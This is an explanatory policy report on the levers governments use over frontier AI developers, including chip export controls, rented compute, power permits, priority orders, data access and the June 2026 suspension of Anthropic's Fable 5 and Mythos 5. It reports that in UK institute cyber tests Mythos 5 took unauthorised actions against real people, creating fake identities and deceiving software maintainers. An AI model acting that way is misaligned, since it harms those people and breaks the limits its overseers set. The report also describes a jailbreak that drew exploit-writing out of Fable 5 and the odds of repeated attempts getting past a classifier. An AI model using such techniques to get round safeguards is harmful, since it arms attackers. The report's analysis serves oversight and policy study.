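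The public may learn much less than officials do about what AI companies are building. Testers who rely on a company's cooperation have a reason to be careful about what they publish, and the voluntary 30-day access in the June 2026 order comes with confidentiality protections and classified benchmarks. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. But secrecy leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the government tested a model well, or to know what it did with the results.

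### What governments still can't see

A frontier developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Such a model could help write its successor's code, and thieves could steal it. Biden's order would have covered such a model because it required companies to report training whether or not they planned a release. The June 2026 order invites companies to share a model shortly before releasing it more widely, so the government's testers may never see one that stays inside the company.

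California has partly closed this gap. Its largest developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. But the developer writes the assessment and the summary, and the office has far less experience with frontier models than CAISI has.

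Poor security is easy to hide until somebody exploits it. Belfield uses a scale from the research organisation RAND. At level 3, a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and at level 5 it can withstand the most capable states. In 2024 he wrote that no company had reached level 3. Companies have probably improved since then, but a published security policy is poor evidence that they have. The Accord's signatories promised to hire external auditors, who could in principle look more closely, though the companies will be paying them.

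A company might also conceal a whole training run. Belfield describes a proposal to catch this by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for unreported training. The test protects the company's secrets because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is doing. But chips in a modern data centre are also busy serving customers, so a late solution proves very little. Auditors would still have to look at the company's records or, as Belfield suggests for a later stage, inspect the site.

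A government sometimes finds out from another company. According to the Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud division warned American officials in 2026 about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Cloud companies are well placed to notice such problems, but Amazon also competes with Anthropic, so officials who act on such warnings need a way to check them independently.

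## How do governments steer the chips, power and data that AI companies need?

A government can influence an AI company through the chips, electricity and data that go into its models, without regulating the models themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips have had most of the attention. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can usually detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, whereas anyone with a dataset or an algorithm can copy it. Computing power is also easy to measure, and only a few firms design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print them.

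A state can use these properties to see who is able to build advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules by withholding chips. Belfield, one of the paper's lead authors, proposes enforcing rules on domestic companies by letting only those that submit to oversight accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. The United States has no such law. Its chip controls apply to exports, so they barely affect an American developer whose data centres are all in the country.

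The supply chain for AI chips is still extremely concentrated. According to Belfield, many steps in making them have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59. The huge data centres of the past two years are also harder to hide than earlier ones.

Denying access has proved more difficult. Sastry and colleagues expected smuggling and evasion, but Chinese companies have also found a simpler way to get access by renting chips in other countries. A government can count the chips a company sells and still not know who is using them a year later. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have. Moonshot built Kimi K3 even though it cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

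### How a chip licence works

An American company that wants to export an advanced AI chip applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The application names the product, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau consults other departments and then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. If its published policy is a "presumption of denial", it will almost certainly refuse, while "case-by-case review" gives officials wide discretion. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

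The first version of these controls, from October 2022, relied partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections to China. A year later the Bureau replaced that test with one based on "performance density", roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The Bureau also required licences for exports to more than 40 countries, to stop buyers from passing chips on to China.

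Rules like these cover every exporter, but the Bureau can also tell one company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence. In April 2025 it did this to Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the existing rules. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result.

President Biden's last major chip policy, the "diffusion" rule of January 2025, was much more ambitious. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier access for eighteen close allies and import limits for most other countries. It would also have restricted where American cloud companies could put their computing power, which would have affected frontier developers at home. Malaysia was part of the worry behind the rule. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the country had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in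 a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that the administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. The older controls on China stayed in force, but the administration took eighteen months to replace the rest.

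### Selling licences to sell

In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 chip and that the government would take 25%. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products.

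The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The government therefore collects the money by requiring the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China and charging a 25% tariff when they enter the United States. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026), the January 2026 rule also requires independent testing in the United States and caps sales to China and Macau at half the number of chips sold to customers in the United States.

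Critics of revenue sharing worry that it gives the government a reason to approve sales it would otherwise consider dangerous. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the head of the Bureau pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. But the money is probably not much of a temptation. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October 2026, and 25% of that is $600 million, a trivial sum for the federal government. The precedent seems more worrying, because if officials can charge for one licence, every company that needs a licence has to wonder what they will ask for.

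Nvidia and AMD asked for licences to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the Bureau approved over 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The request exceeded the three million chips in the Council on Foreign Relations' worst case. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

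Far fewer chips reached China, at least at first. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Sales then picked up, but in November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not let them in. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. It also reportedly fears hidden vulnerabilities in the H200, because the chips pass through American territory (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*, 2026). The tariff arrangement may therefore have made them harder to sell. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

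A licence gives the United States leverage only over a buyer that wants the chips. China's chipmakers are still behind, but Beijing was apparently willing to accept slower progress in exchange for less dependence on Nvidia.

### Renting chips abroad

Since October 2023 the rules had barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but they did not clearly cover a data centre in Malaysia that bought chips for itself and rented them to a Chinese company. Data centres in the region grew quickly, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas rental by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after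 Nvidia whiplash*. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling is much higher, at a third, but it covers the chips already in China in 2025, and neither smuggling figure can be very reliable.

The Bureau finally acted against renting in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China, or from 21 other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

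Score of one H100 = 1,980 × 8 = 15,840

Chips needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758

This is a small cluster by current standards. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for training runs, 758 such chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a low threshold makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting up an order. A Chinese developer that wanted 100,000 chips would have to rent them from more than 130 data centres, and the rule counts data centres together if they share workloads.

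The rule also covers chips that are already installed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) explains that a data centre already providing "significant" computing power to such companies has 90 days to get a licence to continue. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. American companies' own data centres there are exempt if their suppliers send the Bureau monthly reports, which should help the government see where American cloud companies are putting their chips.

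WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau has the legal authority for all of this. The Bureau used to say that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it supported a bill that would let it regulate remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The Bureau now says that supplying chips for Chinese customers to rent has been illegal since 2023, although some data centres built their businesses on the assumption that it was legal. A foreign operator could challenge the rule in an American court, but it would risk losing its supply of Nvidia chips while it waited for a ruling.

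The Bureau can also put a single company on its Entity List, which bars others from exporting controlled goods to that company without a licence. On 23 November it added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, along with six other companies in South-East Asia. A listing takes effect quickly, but officials may take a long time to decide on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling. Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers got in touch. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

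Chip controls have also become something governments bargain over. In September 2025 the Bureau extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Less than two months later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports. China has leverage too, because it produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Its ban on selling gallium and two other minerals to the United States is on hold until 27 January 2027. Because China could reinstate that ban, an American threat to tighten chip controls is less credible than the concentration of the chip supply chain would suggest.

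### Tracking chips and serving Americans first

Congress may soon require exporters to keep track of their chips. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a mechanism for detecting diversion to countries such as China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the department choose the mechanism, and that it could settle for "periodic" inspections. If an operator knew when an inspection was due, it could move the evidence beforehand.

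The strictest option is to check each chip's location electronically. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. A chip that never answers could be in China or merely disconnected.

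The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track their chips' location. Tracking would do little about renting, since a chip in Malaysia can serve a Chinese customer without leaving the place where it is allowed to be.

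The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips that companies wanted to sell to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill in 2025. A weaker version survives in the conditions for selling H200 chips to China, which require that the sales not reduce the supply available to American customers. Giving American buyers priority would help American developers as a group, but officials couldn't choose among them, so the government would gain little leverage over any one developer.

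The Gain AI Act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, has since turned to the AI Overwatch Act. It would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to this year's defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act and a third measure on chipmaking machines. None of the three is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Overwatch Act would also take some discretion away from the president. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he suggested in November that China might be allowed Blackwell chips in two or three years.

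### Electricity and land

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and several levels of government can stop it from getting that electricity. The federal government controls a lot of land and many environmental permits. States regulate the utilities and, with regional grid operators, decide much of how huge new customers are connected to the grid. Counties and cities control local building.

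In January 2025 President Biden tried to use federal land to influence frontier developers. He ordered agencies to lease sites for AI data centres to companies that agreed to meet security standards and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July. His own order offers federal land and faster environmental reviews to large projects, such as those that need more than 100 megawatts, but contains much less about what companies do with their models. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

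Offering federal sites gives the government little influence over AI companies as long as they can build on private land. It would have more if companies could no longer get power or local permission for private sites, which is starting to look possible. Texas, one of the most popular states for data centres, paused data-centre approvals in August 2026. Such a pause delays every company with a project awaiting approval, even those on good terms with the government, but does not affect data centres that are already running. An AI developer can look for a site in another state, but its cloud supplier may already have bought land and ordered equipment in Texas.

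Texas also has some authority over data centres that are already running. A 2025 state law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be ready to cut their demand in a grid emergency. The federal government used its own emergency powers during a winter storm in January 2026, when the Energy Department authorised the Texas grid operator to have data centres run their backup generators. These state and federal powers take effect within hours, but they exist to prevent blackouts, and a court would probably object if officials used them to punish a developer for its safety policies.

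Companies can avoid part of this by generating their own electricity. xAI, now part of SpaceX, ran gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis while it waited for more power from the grid. Turbines pollute the air, so they required a different permit. The county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025, after a long argument with residents and environmental groups. A county could in principle have more influence over a frontier developer's next model than most federal agencies, although it would be bargaining over air quality and jobs rather than AI.

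The federal government is trying to take over some of this authority from the states. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked federal energy regulators to set rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission grid. Such rules would probably speed up construction. They would also move a valuable form of leverage from many state officials, who rarely coordinate, to a few federal ones.

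### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand information, also lets the president put the government's orders ahead of everyone else's. The Pentagon already does this hundreds of thousands of times a year, mostly for routine military supplies.

If the Pentagon wanted 50,000 chips for a classified data centre, it could place a "rated" order with Nvidia under the Defense Production Act. Nvidia would normally have to accept the order and fill it ahead of ordinary ones if that was necessary to deliver on time. It would have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order, depending on the rating, and would pass the rating on to its American suppliers. A frontier developer expecting those chips would get them later and could not recover damages from Nvidia for the delay, because the Act protects companies that break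 contracts to comply with it.

The same approach should work faster for cloud capacity, because the chips are already running. An order to Amazon or Microsoft could displace other customers within weeks. The Act covers services as well as goods, but a company can refuse to supply a service that it does not normally supply, and a cloud company might argue that the order asked for one.

The Act doesn't cover most of the manufacturing. TSMC's factories in Taiwan do not have to obey an American priority order, so the government can have its Nvidia orders filled first but can't easily increase the supply of chips. The president also has a broader power to allocate materials, but before controlling their general distribution in the civilian market, he must find that they are scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

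Presidents have used the Act to redirect a commercial product before. In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, President Clinton ordered suppliers to keep selling natural gas to a utility that was close to bankruptcy, and President Bush briefly continued the order. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, but that dispute was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude. No order redirecting AI chips or cloud capacity from a frontier developer has become public. A small order might go unnoticed among the routine ones, but one that delayed a major training run would be hard to hide, particularly from a listed company's shareholders.

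The government addresses a priority order to a supplier, and the supplier largely decides which customers have to wait. Such an order is therefore a poor way to target a particular developer, unless that developer depends heavily on one cloud company. Officials who wanted chips for a favoured developer would have to show that its work served national defence, which would not be difficult if it had a military contract. Congress must also keep renewing these powers.

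### Data

Some of the data that AI companies want belongs to governments. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, instructing the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform for training scientific AI models. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Decades of results from nuclear and materials research are not on the public web, so the government can decide who sees them and on what terms. Because so many large companies have signed agreements, excluding one of them would be a noticeable penalty, but it would hurt the company's scientific products far more than its chatbot or coding agent.

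Developers' access to the rest of their data depends on copyright law. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether training on protected work is "fair use". In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had infringed copyright by building a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, equal to 60% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2025, though in 2026 it took in that amount about every twelve days. Congress could settle the question by writing an explicit exception, as Japan did in 2018. A government could offer an exception in return for something it wanted from the industry, but the exception would have to apply to everybody, and legislation is slow.

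Regulators can act faster when a company has obtained personal data unlawfully. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a small photo-storage company, delete the facial recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures. A frontier model is worth billions of dollars, so the threat of having to delete it could be powerful. But a large developer would fight a deletion order in court for years, and the regulator would have to show that the unlawfully obtained data justified destroying the whole model.

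Governments also restrict where data can go and how companies can use it. Since April 2025 an American rule has barred or restricted deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to sensitive data about large numbers of Americans. The threshold depends on the type of data and is lowest for genomes, at 100 people. The rule mainly affects which foreign suppliers, investors and staff a company can use. European privacy law can cut a developer off from its customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check.

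Officials can also obtain people's conversations with AI models. American investigators can get a warrant for them, and a 2018 law extends such warrants to data that American companies store abroad. Private lawsuits can have similar effects. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep conversations that its users had deleted, and the company had to keep preserving new ones until September. These powers mostly help a government learn about users rather than influence the developer. They can still hurt the developer if foreign customers decide that an American service is not private enough.

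### How data compares with compute

| Lever | Whom it affects | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Export rule for a type of chip | Every exporter and its foreign customers | Often on publication |
| Letter or Entity List entry | A named company | Almost immediately |
| Location tracking | Every exporter of advanced chips | Up to a year after the law passes |
| Lease of a federal site | The company chosen | Years, including construction |
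| Pause on data-centre approvals | Every project waiting in that state | Immediately for projects, later for the supply of compute |
| Emergency power order | Power plants and large users in one region | Hours |
| Priority order for chips or cloud capacity | A named supplier, and through it other customers | Weeks or months |
| Access to government datasets | The companies chosen | Months |
| Copyright exception | The whole industry | Years |
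| Privacy order | A named company | Days |

Data gives states much less leverage than compute. A developer that has already copied the public web can keep using its copy, and it can generate some of the data it needs with its own models or buy it from other suppliers. But it needs new chips every year or two to keep up with its rivals, and it can get them from very few places. The privacy order in the table works quickly because it threatens a company's sales, and it would work in much the same way if the company did not need new training data.

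If further progress came to depend on records that only governments hold, such as health data or classified research, access to them would become much more valuable. Better algorithms could also reduce the influence governments gain from controlling compute. For now, the US government can act against a foreign buyer of chips within days, but it has mostly indirect means of acting against an American developer, such as issuing a priority order to the developer's cloud supplier or delaying the developer's next data centre.

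## Can a government stop or restrict the release of a model?

American developers do not need a licence to release an AI model. But in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their launch, by treating their use by foreigners as an export. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models, in an order that appeared to rule out compulsory licensing.

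### The order of 2 June

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, press reports in early May said that the administration might make reviews compulsory in response to Anthropic's Mythos. But the order the president signed a month later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets each developer decide whether to take part.

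The order gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the central role. Officials develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can with a federal standard. The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so the scheme would not cover a model that was dangerous only in other ways.

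A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Trusted partners get a model before the public does, so the government's access can start earlier than the 30 days before public release that press accounts often describe. If a company gave its partners a month with the model, the government could have it 60 days before ordinary customers.

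The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure by giving defenders a head start on attackers. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. Early access also has commercial value, because a bank on the list can use better software than a competitor that is not. Ropes & Gray expects this may create a tiered system of customers.

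The order also told the Treasury to form a cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), and AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which ones to patch first. This should help because AI models can report flaws much faster than a small team of programmers can fix them. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks late. Ropes & Gray warns that companies that share information about flaws may have to hand it over in a lawsuit.

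The clause on licensing provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A later section preserves the powers that other laws give federal agencies, and another provides that the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. A developer therefore couldn't use the order to resist a licence requirement that officials imposed under export law.

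### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day and left its older models running.

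On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited group. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the group as government organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls them "government-approved" organisations, which could include private companies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

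### Letters and deemed exports

Commerce did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can send a company an "is-informed" letter. Exporters normally check a public list to see whether their products need a licence. With an is-informed letter, such as the one Nvidia received about its H20 chip, Commerce can privately require one company to get a licence even if the public rules do not. If officials then grant no licences, the requirement amounts to a ban.

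A letter about exports can affect people who never leave the United States, because Commerce treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The reasoning is that a foreign engineer who learns to make advanced chips in California can take the knowledge home. The rule normally exempts permanent residents, but Anthropic's account of the directive mentions no exemption.

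The rule fits a chatbot awkwardly. An engineer who studies a chip design learns how to make the chip, but a customer who asks Fable 5 a question learns almost nothing about how to build the model. Commerce had also previously said that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. Officials could reply that the danger is the model's hacking ability, which a foreign user can exploit without having a copy of the model. Anthropic complied with the directive, so no court had to resolve the dispute.

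CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality, so a French engineer in Boston could be mistaken for an American. Many people also use a model through an employer or another company's software, and Anthropic may know nothing about them.

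Under the Export Control Reform Act, a company can face civil penalties even for unintentional violations, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by keeping the models on for customers who were probably American. The directive also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, presumably including some of the people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

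### Was the government right to act?

The government has given little public explanation, so what is known of its case comes mostly from Anthropic and the press. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had reported it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes a prompt that could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic describes the technique more mildly, as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

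These descriptions are closer than they sound, because a model has to find a flaw before it can either fix or exploit it. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, and its safeguards did much to keep the more dangerous abilities from the public. An official who knew how useful the NSA reportedly found Mythos had good reason to worry on hearing that somebody had bypassed those safeguards. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so if the jailbreak had been serious, even a few days' delay could have done a lot of harm.

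Later tests made the worry about the underlying model more credible. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including creating fake identities and deceiving the people who maintain software. But the testers had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. The results are therefore evidence of what Mythos 5 can do without those safeguards, but only weak evidence of how easily a user of Fable 5 could have got round them.

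The focus on foreigners is harder to defend. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, but the directive didn't restrict American users. It protected the public from them only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. Officials therefore seem to have chosen this scope because of the law available to them, though they may also have expected a full shutdown.

Anthropic's best objection is that the technique gave attackers nothing new. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 protected almost nobody, because attackers could have switched to a competitor's model. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but rivals and independent researchers could check its claim.

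Anthropic also argued that the government had set an impossible standard. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that every model has narrower jailbreaks, and that recalling a model for one of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials treated every company alike. This seems too strong, because a government could reasonably tolerate a narrow jailbreak in a weak model but not in a very capable one, provided it explained where the line was.

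The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Just Security's analysis also raises doubts, calling the letter's breadth "unprecedented" because it covered every foreigner in the world. Is-informed letters are common in the chip trade, but they usually concern particular customers. The analysis also describes the power to send them as one over activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It is not obvious how a prompt that finds software flaws relates to such weapons, although Commerce's regulations allow similar letters on some other grounds, such as military use. Anthropic would have had trouble getting a court to consider this quickly,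 because Congress has exempted decisions under the Act from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies.

Just Security also asks why Commerce singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year. Retaliation is possible, but there is no public evidence of it. Amazon had reported a problem with Fable 5 in particular, and within weeks officials were also pressuring OpenAI. Just Security concedes that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to send private letters to individual companies.

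### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic needed only a modest technical change to get the models back. It trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted.

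A 99% success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice, attempts are not independent, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. The company also says that in the rare cases where the model answers, it gives too little detail to help an attacker. But the figure applies to only one technique, and someone who found a different one could put the company back in the position it was in on 12 June.

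Anthropic's other commitments may matter for longer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that it had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic also set up a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is. The scale could help the companies as much as the government, because if officials accepted it, they would find it harder to recall a model over a jailbreak rated as minor.

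Anthropic never conceded that the original technique was dangerous. It still describes what the technique allowed as routine defensive work, so the two sides settled the dispute without agreeing on what had justified it.

### Who chose the users in July?

OpenAI came under pressure without receiving a public directive. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported on 1 July that the company had been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government then worked closely with OpenAI until the model launched on 9 July, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Google announced on 21 July that it had also given the government 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity version of Gemini, before release.

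*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 17 July 2026) cites two unnamed people who said the administration was deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the early users of Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin, summarising CNBC's report, writes that both companies' partner lists now needed government approval.

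A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, and the White House maintains that participation is voluntary. This doesn't quite contradict the unnamed sources, because officials could leave a company free to release a model while insisting on a say over who gets it first. Under the June order, they are expected to help choose the trusted partners. The disagreement is about who decides if a company and the government want different partners. No known document forbids a company to overrule the government's choice, though no company is known to have done so openly.

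### The framework that followed

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they say they met the 1 August deadline. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official declined to say what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The order classifies the benchmark and threshold, but not the framework. The official replied that the administration did not have to publish something merely because it wasn't secret by law.

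Companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to discuss it. Forlini and Nolan together name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as attendees. Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but there is no public list of participants, and a company that agreed to the framework has not necessarily submitted a particular model. It is also unclear how involved smaller companies are. Forlini's sources say several attended the meeting, while Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

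The available details of the framework come from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it defines neither term clearly. Officials want models that are nearly ready for launch, which people from several agencies then review. They keep the model in a secure environment and log who uses it, and the developer's staff reportedly have limited access during the review.

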